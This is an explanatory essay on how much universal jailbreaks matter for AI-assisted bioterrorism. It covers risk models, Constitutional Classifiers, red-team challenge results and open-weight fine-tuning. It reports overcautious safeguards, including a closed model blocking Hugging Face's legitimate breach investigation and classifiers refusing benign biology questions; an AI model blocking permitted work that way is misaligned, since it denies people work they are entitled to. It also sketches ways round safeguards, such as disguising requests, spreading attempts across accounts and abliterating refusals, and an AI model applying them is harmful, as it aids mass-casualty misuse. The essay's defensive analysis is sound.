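# How much universal jailbreaks matter for catastrophic misuse of AI

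## What a universal jailbreak is and how it could lead to mass harm

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, train them to refuse certain requests. Many also add separate software that screens for dangerous questions and answers. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past these safeguards. Most jailbreaks do little damage, such as when someone gets a chatbot to produce something offensive and posts a screenshot. A universal jailbreak is more serious because one method works across many harmful questions, enough to support a long project. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, believes such methods could allow AI to help someone kill very large numbers of people, above all with a biological weapon. Critics doubt that blocking them improves safety much when anyone can download a capable model and remove its refusals.

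The weaker kind, a query-specific jailbreak, works for one question or a narrow topic, and the attacker must rework it for the next. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on his team's work at the UK AI Security Institute (the British government body that tests AI models), Davies contrasts a model's one-off toxic remark with a recipe that a user can follow repeatedly to get harmful and accurate information.

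Researchers define "universal" differently. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, a paper from Anthropic, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) require that the method work reliably on the vast majority of questions in a domain and produce detailed, specific answers. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) require a procedure that is automatic, or trivial for a person to carry out, and that turns any question into a prompt that gets the answer an unrestricted model would have given. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) set a numerical threshold of a success rate above 75% in at least one domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. A method that fails on a fifth of the questions in a domain would therefore be universal under the leaderboard's definition but not under Clymer and Weinbaum's.

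That missing fifth could matter a lot, because a weapons project needs many correct answers in sequence. Sharma and colleagues argue that a model significantly helps a non-expert only if its answers are reliable (the non-expert can't check them), cover nearly every point where the non-expert needs guidance, and go well beyond general knowledge. Suppose, for illustration, that a project requires answers to 30 questions and a jailbreak has a 90% chance of getting a good answer to each. The chance of getting 30 good answers on the first attempt is 0.9^30, or about 4%. At 99% per question, it is about 74%.

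An attacker can try again, so in practice the loss is more in time and exposure than in outright failure. Clymer and colleagues model the lost time. In their model, Q is the number of hazardous requests a novice gets through per day with an unguarded model, and E(r) is the total time spent evading safeguards over r requests. Someone who would have finished r requests after r/Q days now finishes them after r/Q + E(r) days, with the same chance of success as before. With query-specific jailbreaks, E(r) rises with each new question. With a universal jailbreak, the attacker spends most of that time up front, and E(r) stays nearly flat afterward. Someone willing to give the project three months may run out of patience with query-specific jailbreaks but not with a universal one. Each extra attempt also gives the developer another chance to notice and ban the account.

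The same paper simulates what happens when a universal jailbreak suddenly appears for a model already in use. With its example settings, the yearly risk took about three months to cross the danger threshold, because misuse attempts take weeks or months. A developer who fixed the vulnerability within one month would have been in time. The paper describes this as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and says the approach is hard to justify for threats where a handful of requests is enough to do great harm.

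Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with its ASL-3 protections, the stricter measures it applies to models that might help people with basic training make weapons of mass harm. The measures target long chains of weapons-related assistance and do not aim to stop non-universal jailbreaks or withhold single facts that are commonly available. The difference between universal and non-universal jailbreaks is therefore how much effort an attacker needs, and a patient attacker with many query-specific jailbreaks might still get past the protections.

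### From intent to mass casualties

The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety document for that model, states, "Severe harm requires a chain of successful steps." For a biological attack, the chain begins with a person who wants to kill on a large scale. That person must plan the attack, obtain materials and equipment, do the laboratory work to produce the agent, and release it. If the aim is an epidemic, the disease must then spread on its own.

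Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, put numbers on one version of this chain, in which an individual or a group of up to five people engineers a virus and causes an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. His model has six quantities:

- the number of people at a given level of training
- the share of them who could make a virus in a laboratory
- the share whom the authorities or other obstacles would stop
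- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack takes off into an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does

AI helps most at the laboratory stage of this chain, where the obstacle is skill that people normally learn from practice and from a mentor. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols, and notes that models can pass on some of this hands-on knowledge. In Righetti's scenario, a capable AI coach raises the share of science graduates able to make a virus from about 1% to about 11%. A model could also help with planning by gathering scattered information and pointing out what a beginner would overlook.

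A model can give advice, but it can't deliver equipment or regulated substances, and a jailbreak doesn't stop companies from screening orders for synthetic DNA. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts still see equipment, materials and carrying out complex procedures as significant challenges for novices. A model also has little influence on whether people intend to cause harm, though more people may be tempted to try if the task is easier. Righetti assumes that the rate of attempts doubles among people without a doctorate in laboratory biology.

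Once the virus is released, a chatbot can do little more to help the attacker. Righetti uses the same estimates whether or not the attacker had an AI coach: a chance of about 20% that the virus spreads widely, and 2.5 million deaths if it does. He treats separately the case where AI helps identify a more dangerous virus, which would raise the death toll considerably. The experts he interviewed mostly thought that no single hard step blocks every attempt today, and that removing one would not guarantee success.

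Forecasters reason similarly about laboratory skill, expecting a large improvement at one step to produce a smaller increase in overall risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they associated a fivefold AI advantage in a laboratory trial with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

### Closed models, open-weight models and marginal risk

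How much a jailbreak adds also depends on what the attacker could have done without it. People can use a closed model only through its developer's service, where the developer can monitor traffic, block answers, ban accounts and fix weaknesses. Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters, or "weights", of an open-weight model. Its developer can't see what happens on other people's machines and, as Bengio and colleagues stress, can't recall the copies.

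Anyone who holds a model's weights can also fine-tune it, which means training it further to change its behaviour. Fine-tuning has many legitimate uses, such as adapting a model to a minority language or to medical notes, but it can remove the model's refusals, and an attacker who has done that doesn't need a jailbreak. Davies reports real progress on guarding some closed models, but much less where attackers can manipulate the weights directly.

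Uplift is how much more an attacker can do with a model than with the best alternative. Many studies compare people using AI with people who have only the internet, so they can't show what a closed model adds for someone who already has a good open-weight model. Marginal risk is the risk that a model or a release adds beyond what existing tools already allow. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), an open model that only replicates cheap and accessible capabilities adds minimal risk, but most current evaluations don't systematically compare models with such baselines.

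The same reasoning applies to jailbreaks of closed models. A perfect universal jailbreak gives an attacker almost nothing new if the model is no better than one they can download for free. But marginal risk is incomplete as the only test. Bengio and colleagues point out that a series of releases can greatly increase total risk even if each adds an acceptable amount over the one before.

### What a defence is worth

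A short expression brings these pieces together. It is an illustration made for this text, and it gives the expected number of deaths that a defence averts per year:

V = N × d × (p_u − p_o) × H

N is the number of attempts per year, and d is the share of them that the defence stops. An attempt's chance of success is p_u with an unguarded frontier model (one of the most capable available) and p_o with the best alternative. H is the number of deaths per successful attack.

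The formula subtracts p_o because attackers whom the defence stops can still turn to the next best tool, with which they succeed with probability p_o. Without the defence, expected deaths are N × p_u × H. With it, a share d of the attackers succeed with probability p_o, while the rest still succeed with probability p_u. V is the difference in expected deaths between the two cases.

As an invented example, suppose there are 10 attempts a year and a defence stops half of them from getting the model's help (d = 0.5). Each attempt has a 1% chance of success with that help (p_u) and a 0.4% chance without it (p_o), and each success kills 1,000,000 people (H). Expected deaths would be 100,000 a year with an unguarded model and 70,000 with a guarded one, so the defence would prevent 30,000 deaths a year (V). If a better open-weight model then raised p_o to 0.9%, V would fall to 5,000 even though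 the defence was as strong as before. If p_o reached 1%, V would be zero.

These figures keep the arithmetic simple but are far too pessimistic to serve as a forecast, since they imply a one-in-ten chance of a catastrophe every year. Righetti's central estimate for his lone-attacker scenario is an annual chance of 0.15% at baseline, rising to 1.0% if AI becomes a good coach for both laboratory work and planning and nobody adds safeguards. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Such estimates are very uncertain, and the range around the higher figure runs from 1,200 to 305,000. Six experts and five forecasters who reviewed his work gave somewhat lower medians, 2,000 rising to 8,000. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists about the chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. Their median answer was 0.3% a year, or 1.5%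 if models gained certain capabilities.

On Righetti's central figures, a defence that cancelled half of the increase would avert about 6,000 expected deaths a year, provided attackers had no comparable model to turn to. That is far fewer than 30,000, but still a large number for a software safeguard.

The most similar published calculation is by Clymer and colleagues, who multiply the number of attempts by the damage per success and by the chance of success, averaged over how long attackers persist. They calculate this with and without the AI assistant and take the difference. Their result is the risk an assistant still adds with its safeguards on, whereas V is the risk the safeguards remove. With the invented numbers and a much better defence, d = 0.9, V would be 54,000, and the guarded model would still add 6,000 deaths over the best alternative.

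The expression gives every attacker the same odds of success. But a defence will mostly stop the clumsy ones, who were the least likely to succeed anyway, so this assumption tends to make V too high. The expression also leaves out that some of the people stopped will give up instead of looking for another tool, which tends to make V too low.

Most of the disagreement about universal jailbreaks is about one of these quantities. One example is d, which counts the attackers that defences stop. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic consider defence against universal jailbreaks tractable, and OpenAI's *Safety Overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the newer model resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Davies is more cautious. His team had broken every model it tried, although the time this took rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months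 apart. Both sides could be right, because a defence that takes a specialist seven hours to break might still stop most novices, at least until a specialist publishes the jailbreak.

Critics who think open-weight models make the whole effort pointless are claiming that p_o is close to p_u or soon will be. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats it as unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones. The best alternative could also be another company's closed model. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol with their methods but many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and they warn that attackers stopped by one company could switch to another's model. One company's defence is therefore worth less while a rival's is weak. Those who hold that robustness (the effort it takes to get past a model's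 safeguards) matters more as models improve are assuming that p_u will rise faster than p_o.

Whether the danger is real depends on p_u and N. OpenAI treats the GPT-5.6 models as highly capable in biology for safety purposes, and SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found the strongest of them highly capable on all of SecureBio's biology benchmarks with the content filters off. Sceptics answer that doing well on benchmarks is different from succeeding in a laboratory. Righetti notes that bioterrorist attacks have historically been very rare, and that some experts consider claims that AI makes them more likely speculative. If the sceptics are right, V is small even for a perfect defence, and the money might do more good if spent on other AI risks.

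## The case that robustness matters more as models improve

Anthropic thinks the danger is plausible enough to prepare for before anyone has proved it. It argues that models can already help a novice work towards a weapon of mass harm, or soon will, and that a novice would need such help many times during a project. If universal jailbreaks are hard to find, most people who might attempt such a project will either fail to get the help or reveal themselves while trying.

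When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it hadn't determined whether the model was capable enough to need the ASL-3 protections, and it applied them as a precaution. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) asked whether AI companies' tests measure how much a model would help an amateur. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) concedes that the danger is "not yet empirically established" and that nobody can quantify it from real-world statistics. There is more evidence now, including OpenAI's and SecureBio's ratings of the GPT-5.6 models, but it still comes from benchmarks.

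The second step concerns how a novice would use the model. After consulting outside specialists, Anthropic expects that a non-expert would need dozens of queries over weeks or months, so it concentrates on universal jailbreaks. The company admits that someone might instead get a good plan in a short session and carry it out without further help. It considers this less likely and leaves it out of its main analysis, and it says its protection against this scenario is weaker.

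That exception could grow as models improve. If a model can fit the guidance for a whole project into a few long answers, a query-specific jailbreak will help an attacker nearly as much as a universal one. Progress would then weaken the reason for concentrating on universal jailbreaks, even as it raises the stakes of misuse.

The third step depends on how jailbreaks spread. Anthropic says that when it first promised these protections, universal jailbreaks were widely accessible and almost anyone could use them. Its main worry is still that a skilled person will publish one and unskilled people will copy it. It thinks attackers are less likely to develop their own, obtain a private one, abuse the exemptions it gives to vetted users, or steal the model's weights. So it tries both to make universal jailbreaks hard to find and to learn of them early. It pays outsiders between $1,500 and $26,000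 per universal jailbreak reported, hires firms to watch forums and black markets, and runs slower, more powerful classifiers over past conversations. It says it can often fix a weakness in one to ten days, which is short compared with a project lasting months.

### What Anthropic has promised

In the expression for a defence's value, better models raise the chance that an attack succeeds with the model's help, so stopping each attacker prevents more expected harm. Better models may also change who the attackers are. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends what the whole industry should do at each level of capability. Where models can help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, developers should show that individuals and small teams can't reliably get past the safeguards. Where models can replace the few specialists able to design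 new weapons of this kind, the safeguards should also hold against well-funded, well-staffed groups. Once AI can automate the work of top research teams, the safeguards should hold against groups backed by leading states.

Anthropic's own reasoning implies that robustness has to rise faster than the company has unilaterally committed to raise it. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company rewrote its policy in February 2026 and dropped an earlier commitment to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place, arguing that less careful developers would then take the lead. It still committed to maintain the ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors did. In the July version of the policy, the company promises to "maintain or improve" them, with classifiers at least as robust as its first ones, but gives no guarantee against attackers who keep adapting.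 For models that could help design new weapons, it promises to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses.

### How Constitutional Classifiers work

The main technical defence is safeguard classifiers, separate AI systems that read prompts and answers and block dangerous ones. Sharma and colleagues call theirs Constitutional Classifiers because the training starts from a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content to allow and block. For example, it allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

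Claude uses this list to write many example prompts and answers of both kinds. The researchers then translate some of the examples and rewrite others in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers learn to recognise forbidden subjects even when they are disguised. They also add harmless questions from a contractor to train the classifiers not to block acceptable requests. In the original design, one classifier checked the user's prompt and another checked the answer as the model wrote it, and either could stop the exchange. When a new jailbreak appears, the developer can generate similar examples and retrain the classifiers.

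The first results, from February 2025, concern models that are long out of date. Sharma and colleagues invited outsiders to attack a prototype safeguard on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Over two months, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. Nobody found one, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run.

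The team built a more practical version and tested it with 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts. The classifiers cut the share of prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and compute use rose by 23.7%. At that point, human attackers had tested only the impractical version.

A week-long public challenge followed, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who got past at least the first question spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. No one cleared all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did after that. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline. It estimates that each of the four needed at least 33 hours and that they averaged 50. After clearing seven questions, they needed at least three more hours of active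 work to clear the eighth.

Most of the jailbroken answers were also less detailed than those of a model without safeguards. On the sixth question, jailbroken answers averaged 6.0 points for specific details, against 9.6 for the unguarded model. On the second, they scored slightly higher, at 4.8 against 4.4. Anthropic notes that participants moved on as soon as they had a passing score, so stopping early probably explains part of the shortfall.

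The challenge was easier than a real attack in some respects. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though it would normally have patched them. But it warned that the classifiers it later deployed were smaller and tuned to refuse less, so they might be easier to beat.

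### The 2026 version

By January 2026 the company had a second generation of classifiers, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They had found in further testing of the first generation that attackers could hide a request among harmless material or have the model disguise its answer. A classifier that read only the answer might then miss the harm. The new system judges the answer together with the prompt.

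It does so in two stages. The first stage is a probe, a very small classifier that uses the numbers the model computes internally as it produces text. Because the model computes these anyway, the probe can check all traffic with almost no extra computation. It passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier, and the system then uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to block them. Anthropic says the system adds about 1% to the computation required. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal.

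Participants then attacked it for about 1,700 hours and found no universal jailbreak. To count as universal, a method had to get answers to all eight test questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. One method got answers to more than five of them after 30 hours' work, and the researchers classed it as a high-risk vulnerability. It could still be very useful to someone who needs most of a chain of answers and can work out the rest.

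Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs:

| Design | Attempts | Methods answering more than five questions | Methods answering all eight | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Prompt and answer judged together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

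The counts are too small to rank the designs very confidently. If attempts are independent, 198,000 attempts at the first generation's rate would find an average of 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities, and would find one or none about 12% of the time. At the rate of the two-stage design without a probe, they would find one or none about half the time. The models and some of the questions also differed between tests. The final system certainly costs less, but there is only weak evidence that it is harder to break than the one before it.

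A universal jailbreak can exist even where the table shows zero. Experts working outside the reward programme found some for the two-stage design without a probe, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

### What outside testers found

The UK AI Security Institute's attack times suggest that gains in robustness are real but narrow. The team broke one model in ten minutes, using a public attack it already knew. Davies credits the roughly fortyfold rise in attack time since then to companies' deliberate investment in classifiers and special training. More capable models were only slightly harder to break in a competition that his team ran with the company Gray Swan. This supports Anthropic's case for spending on robustness. A model that gets better at biology doesn't become much harder to jailbreak, so the danger grows unless the developer pays for a defence.

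Companies have mostly focused their work on robustness on a few subjects. The institute's team took about five hours to break one model's safeguards on biological misuse, and about ten minutes to break them on other kinds of harmful request. This helps explain why people can post embarrassing screenshots of a model whose developer calls it robust. Davies also says his team's attacks have become more sophisticated each time the defences improved, and he thinks developers are a long way from stopping dedicated adversaries.

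Tests on the Claude Fable generation point the same way. In July 2026 Timm and colleagues tried 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 expert-built ones on four companies' models. They found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and from this they estimate that an attacker using their toolkit would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find one. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that $58 was enough for Grok 4.5. Grok 4.5 also fits Davies's point about subjects. Testing with expert-built jailbreaks found ten universal methods for biology on its predecessor but none on Grok 4.5, while its other defences were no better overall.

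The $14,000 figure is a lower bound for one type of attack. The team left out methods that keep adjusting a prompt in response to the model's answers, and these methods are often more powerful. A well-funded group could also afford many times that sum. Still, the results seem to have surprised even specialists. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, the nonprofit behind the leaderboard, and The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* describes him as fairly pessimistic until recently about whether such defences could work.

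Anthropic reported that testers had found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, but said that someone probably would eventually. In June 2026 a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots of what he called a Fable 5 jailbreak, covering chemistry and explosives among other subjects. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that they did not show one. AIM Intelligence, a Seoul security company, said it took 30 minutes to get instructions for sarin and smallpox from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to CIO Influence's *Leading AI Model Claude Opus 4.6 Bypassed in 30 Minutes*. Screenshots and a vendor's press release are weak evidence that the answers were correct, or that the methods would work across a whole subject.

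Robust safeguards also block some legitimate requests. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block a much wider range of probably harmless requests than in any earlier release. It later adjusted the biology classifiers to trigger on far fewer benign questions. A test result therefore applies to the settings on the day of the test, and a developer may have reason to change them if biologists complain.

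### Attackers who make their own jailbreaks

Even 50 hours is short compared with a weapons project that takes months. In an online debate about Anthropic's policy in early 2026, one critic estimated that basically any model could be jailbroken with roughly ten hours of effort, a minor inconvenience to anyone serious about building a biological weapon. The critic thought it at least 75% likely that jailbreaking would remain a moderate obstacle at most. The critic agreed that nobody had published an easy universal jailbreak, and that if one existed, everyone else would need almost no effort to jailbreak a model. But the critic argued that a serious attacker doesn't need one, because anyone who tries moderately hard can make a jailbreak for a specific query.

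Much depends on whether an attacker gets one answer or all of them for ten hours of work. If each of 30 questions took ten hours, the attacker would spend 300 hours, or more than seven working weeks. The real total would probably be lower, since what works on one question often helps with the next. At three hours each, the minimum for the last question in the public challenge, the total would be 90 hours. That much work would deter a casual attacker, though probably not a committed one.

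The critic's example was weaker than it looked because it involved a chemical weapon, and the ASL-3 measures covered only biological ones at the time. The testers who had publicised it accepted the correction, but said that they had later bypassed the biological filters too, with about 40 person-hours of work, and that the developer had patched the weakness after they reported it. That is four times the critic's estimate, but the work produced a general method and would take one skilled person a single working week. An attacker wouldn't report the weakness, so the developer would have to find it without help.

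Another reply was that searching for a jailbreak exposes the attacker. In the tests of the 2026 classifiers, participants made more than 100 attempts per hour. Someone probing the public service at a similar rate would set off the classifiers repeatedly, and Sharma and colleagues suggest investigating users who do. But an attacker could spread the attempts over several accounts, or practise on a different model first. The published results include the number of jailbreaks and hours, but not how often monitoring would have caught the person responsible.

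Jailbreaks can also make wrong answers more common, which is especially a problem for a novice who can't check them. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4's score on a test of graduate-level science fell from 74% to 49% under one jailbreak and to 32% under another. In the public challenge, participants needed at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader to get through the sixth question, and an attacker working alone has no grader. Anthropic applies the same reasoning in its draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks, which gives a lower score for capability if the user needs expert knowledge to tell which outputs work. However, the protection these errors provide varies with the jailbreak and the attacker. The two jailbreaks lowered accuracy by very different amounts, so attackers may well find others that lower it less, and a trained biologist could catch many of the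 errors.

One participant who defended the classifiers in the debate agreed that the focus on universal jailbreaks is poorly justified against attackers who can develop their own. The importance of this concession depends on how many such attackers there are. Anthropic's threat model assumes few, which seems reasonable while jailbreaking a well-defended model takes rare skill, because few people have both that skill and the wish to cause mass death. But software can increasingly replace the skill. Timm and colleagues' toolkit assembles its attacks automatically, and the experts who broke the two-stage classifiers also had automated tools. If such tools become easy to obtain, an attacker will no longer need to be skilled to develop a jailbreak that nobody else has seen.

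## The case that open-weight models and fine-tuning make the defence pointless

An attacker who can't jailbreak a closed model such as Claude can switch to an open-weight one. Open-weight models are nearly as capable, anyone who downloads one can train away its refusals, and its developer can't monitor how it is then used. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* concludes that even the most robust closed safeguards offer "little practical security" if capable and permissive open models are freely available. In July 2026, David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI czar, made a similar argument about hacking tasks. He saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones handle without issue, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*.

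### How far behind open-weight models are

Estimates of the capability gap between open-weight and closed models mostly run from three to eight months, depending on who measures it and how. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index and lists its newer findings in *Open-weight models*. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests and keeps some unpublished so that developers can't train for them. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a leading Chinese model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compares hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) looks at when a closed model first reached each open model's score on another general index.

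| Source | Date | Open-weight model | Ability compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best available since January | General | 4 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
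| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 months |

The estimated gap between open and closed models depends heavily on the test. On benchmarks that DeepSeek selected, V4 Pro looked about as good as closed models released two months earlier, while CAISI put it eight months behind. *How far behind are open models* also found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so the shortest estimates are probably too short. It is also unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI's figure for hacking fell from the range of 6 to 10 months it had been in for most of 2025, but Epoch AI's general figure was about three months in October 2025 and four the following May.

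The table also has no measure of biology, and CAISI's results suggest that the gap varies by subject. GLM-5.2 scored 91% on a test of graduate-level science, level with Claude Opus 4.8, but only 42% on an unpublished software task where GPT-5.5 scored 78%. If coaching a novice in a laboratory is more like answering science questions than like doing a long software job, the gap in that skill may be smaller than the averages imply, although scores near the top of a test can hide real differences between models.

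The critics' case only requires open models to reach the level at which a model becomes dangerous, even if they still trail the frontier. Claude Opus 4, the first model to get Anthropic's ASL-3 protections, scores 143 on Epoch AI's index. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model released two months later, scores 146, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. By this measure of general capability, people have been able to download a rough equivalent of Opus 4 since the summer of 2025.

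OpenAI directly compared open and closed models in biology that August, when it released gpt-oss-120b with open weights. Its researchers fine-tuned the model to be as capable as they could make it in hazardous biology. It still did worse than o3, the company's closed model from April, and was at most slightly ahead of other open models. Developers have since released much stronger open models, so the result is weak evidence about the gap today.

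Distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, may help open models keep up with closed ones. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in July 2026 that it can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the US frontier but not level with it. If so, each better closed model also leads to better open models a little later. Safeguards that keep dangerous biology out of a model's answers presumably keep it out of the training data taken from those answers, but general scientific skill would still transfer.

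### Why an open model's refusals don't last

Developers mostly teach a model to refuse after it has learned biology. Further training on examples of compliance can undo the refusals and leave the knowledge in place. People can also edit the parameters directly to suppress refusals, a technique called abliteration. AISI says refusal training is often easy to reverse for anyone who has the weights. Testers at several organisations have found that, even without such changes, leading open models answer many dangerous requests that the best-guarded closed models refuse.

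An altered copy of an open-weight model is in effect a universal jailbreak that no developer can patch. One skilled person can make the copy and post it online, and people without that skill can then use it. This undercuts Anthropic's plan to find published jailbreaks and fix them within days.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that customers can also fine-tune some closed models through their developers' services, which raises a similar problem. But the developer of a closed model can at least restrict or withdraw that service.

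Switching to an open model has drawbacks for an attacker. The largest open models need expensive servers, and if the attacker rents time on a hosting platform, its owner could monitor what they do. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the best model that runs on one server scores ten points below the top of a general index, and the best that runs on a single graphics processor scores 23 points below. An attacker who wants complete privacy at home may therefore have to use a considerably weaker model. Renting general-purpose servers avoids much of this problem, since the model's developer doesn't see what happens there and the rental company may not look.

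### Whether open release itself adds risk

Some people say both that closed defences are useless and that open release adds little risk, but both claims can be true only if AI gives an attacker very little help. As before, an attack succeeds with probability p_u using an unguarded frontier model and p_o using the best alternative. Let p_b be its chance of success with the tools that existed before capable open-weight models. Open release adds p_o − p_b to that chance, and a closed model's safeguards prevent a further rise of p_u − p_o. These add up to p_u − p_b, the total help that AI gives. If p_b were 0.2%, p_o 0.9% and p_u 1%, the safeguards would prevent a rise of only 0.1 percentage points, but open release would have added 0.7.

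SecureBio makes only the first claim, and treats permissive open models as a serious hole in the world's defences. Kapoor and colleagues are closer to the second. They argued that existing studies were too weak to establish how much risk open models add, for biological weapons and several other kinds of misuse. To settle such questions they proposed a framework for assessing marginal risk, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises in six steps:

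1. Specify the threat.
2. Analyse the risk that exists without open models.
3. Analyse the defences that exist without them.
4. Give evidence of what releasing the weights adds.
5. Assess how hard it is to defend against that addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The same steps apply to a universal jailbreak of a closed model, if the existing risk now includes open models. The threat is a novice working for months on a virus. The existing tools are the internet and a free model without refusals, and the existing defences include screening of DNA orders. The evidence is insufficient for the fourth step, which requires a trial comparing novices who use the closed model without safeguards with novices who use the best altered open model.

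Kapoor and colleagues wrote in February 2024, when Llama 2 was a leading open model, and they expected the risk to change as models improved. Their argument for measuring risk against a proper baseline holds up better today than any impression that the added risk is small.

Open-source advocates have mostly defended open release without calling closed safeguards useless. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that Hugging Face, Mozilla and Meta also signed, concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because nobody can recall them after release. Its signatories argue that defenders need models comparable to attackers', and that outsiders can find weaknesses in open models and help fix them. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) also argues that open systems are not inherently less secure than closed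 ones.

The experience of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, shows that a safeguard can hold back a defender while an attacker works around it. In July 2026 the company disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into some of its systems. Its security team tried to investigate with a closed American model, but the model's safeguards got in the way, so the team ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 logs. Clem Delangue, the company's chief executive, told Forlini that attackers "obviously don't respect any guardrails" and that defenders need the same capabilities.

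The argument is weaker in biology, where defenders can't repair the damage as fast as a security team can patch a server. Amodei worries that capable models could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending a population against it would take years even in the best case. He thinks no one should assume that broad access favours defenders, and he wants developers to test whether it does before they release a model.

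### Defences outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* that there is reason to doubt model safeguards even if nobody could jailbreak them, because a model sees a request but not what the user will do with the answer. A phishing email can look like any other email, and the malicious part may be a web page that the model never sees. The model would have to refuse to write any emails to be sure of preventing phishing.

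They apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. Most questions from someone developing such a weapon would concern ordinary synthetic biology, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions to be certain of not helping. They conclude that defences against misuse should mainly be placed where attackers use a model's output. For email, that means scanners and lists of dangerous addresses. For biology, it would include companies screening orders for synthetic DNA, which works the same way whether the customer used Claude, an open model or a textbook.

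This is a good argument for DNA screening, but it doesn't make a model's safeguards worthless. Constitutional Classifiers block the more specific and dangerous questions while refusing very little ordinary traffic, so a developer can withhold some of the help without refusing all of it. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others around it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that training models to refuse isn't useless.

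Closed models have a notable advantage because their developers can review hundreds of queries from one account, which together reveal much more about a user's purpose than any single question does. An attacker who switches to a private copy of an open model escapes that review.

### What a lead of a few months is worth

Companies usually release the most capable model in closed form first. AISI describes the delay until open-weight models catch up as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to strengthen computer networks before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. A four-month delay would help less in biology if vaccines and other protections take years, though governments could at least use the time to tighten the rules on DNA orders.

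Delay also prevents some deaths directly. In Righetti's central estimates, good AI coaching adds 12,000 expected deaths a year. Suppose closed models become that good first, open ones follow after a fixed lag of L years, and safeguards stop half of the attackers from using the closed ones. The total number of expected deaths averted is then

0.5 × 12,000 × L

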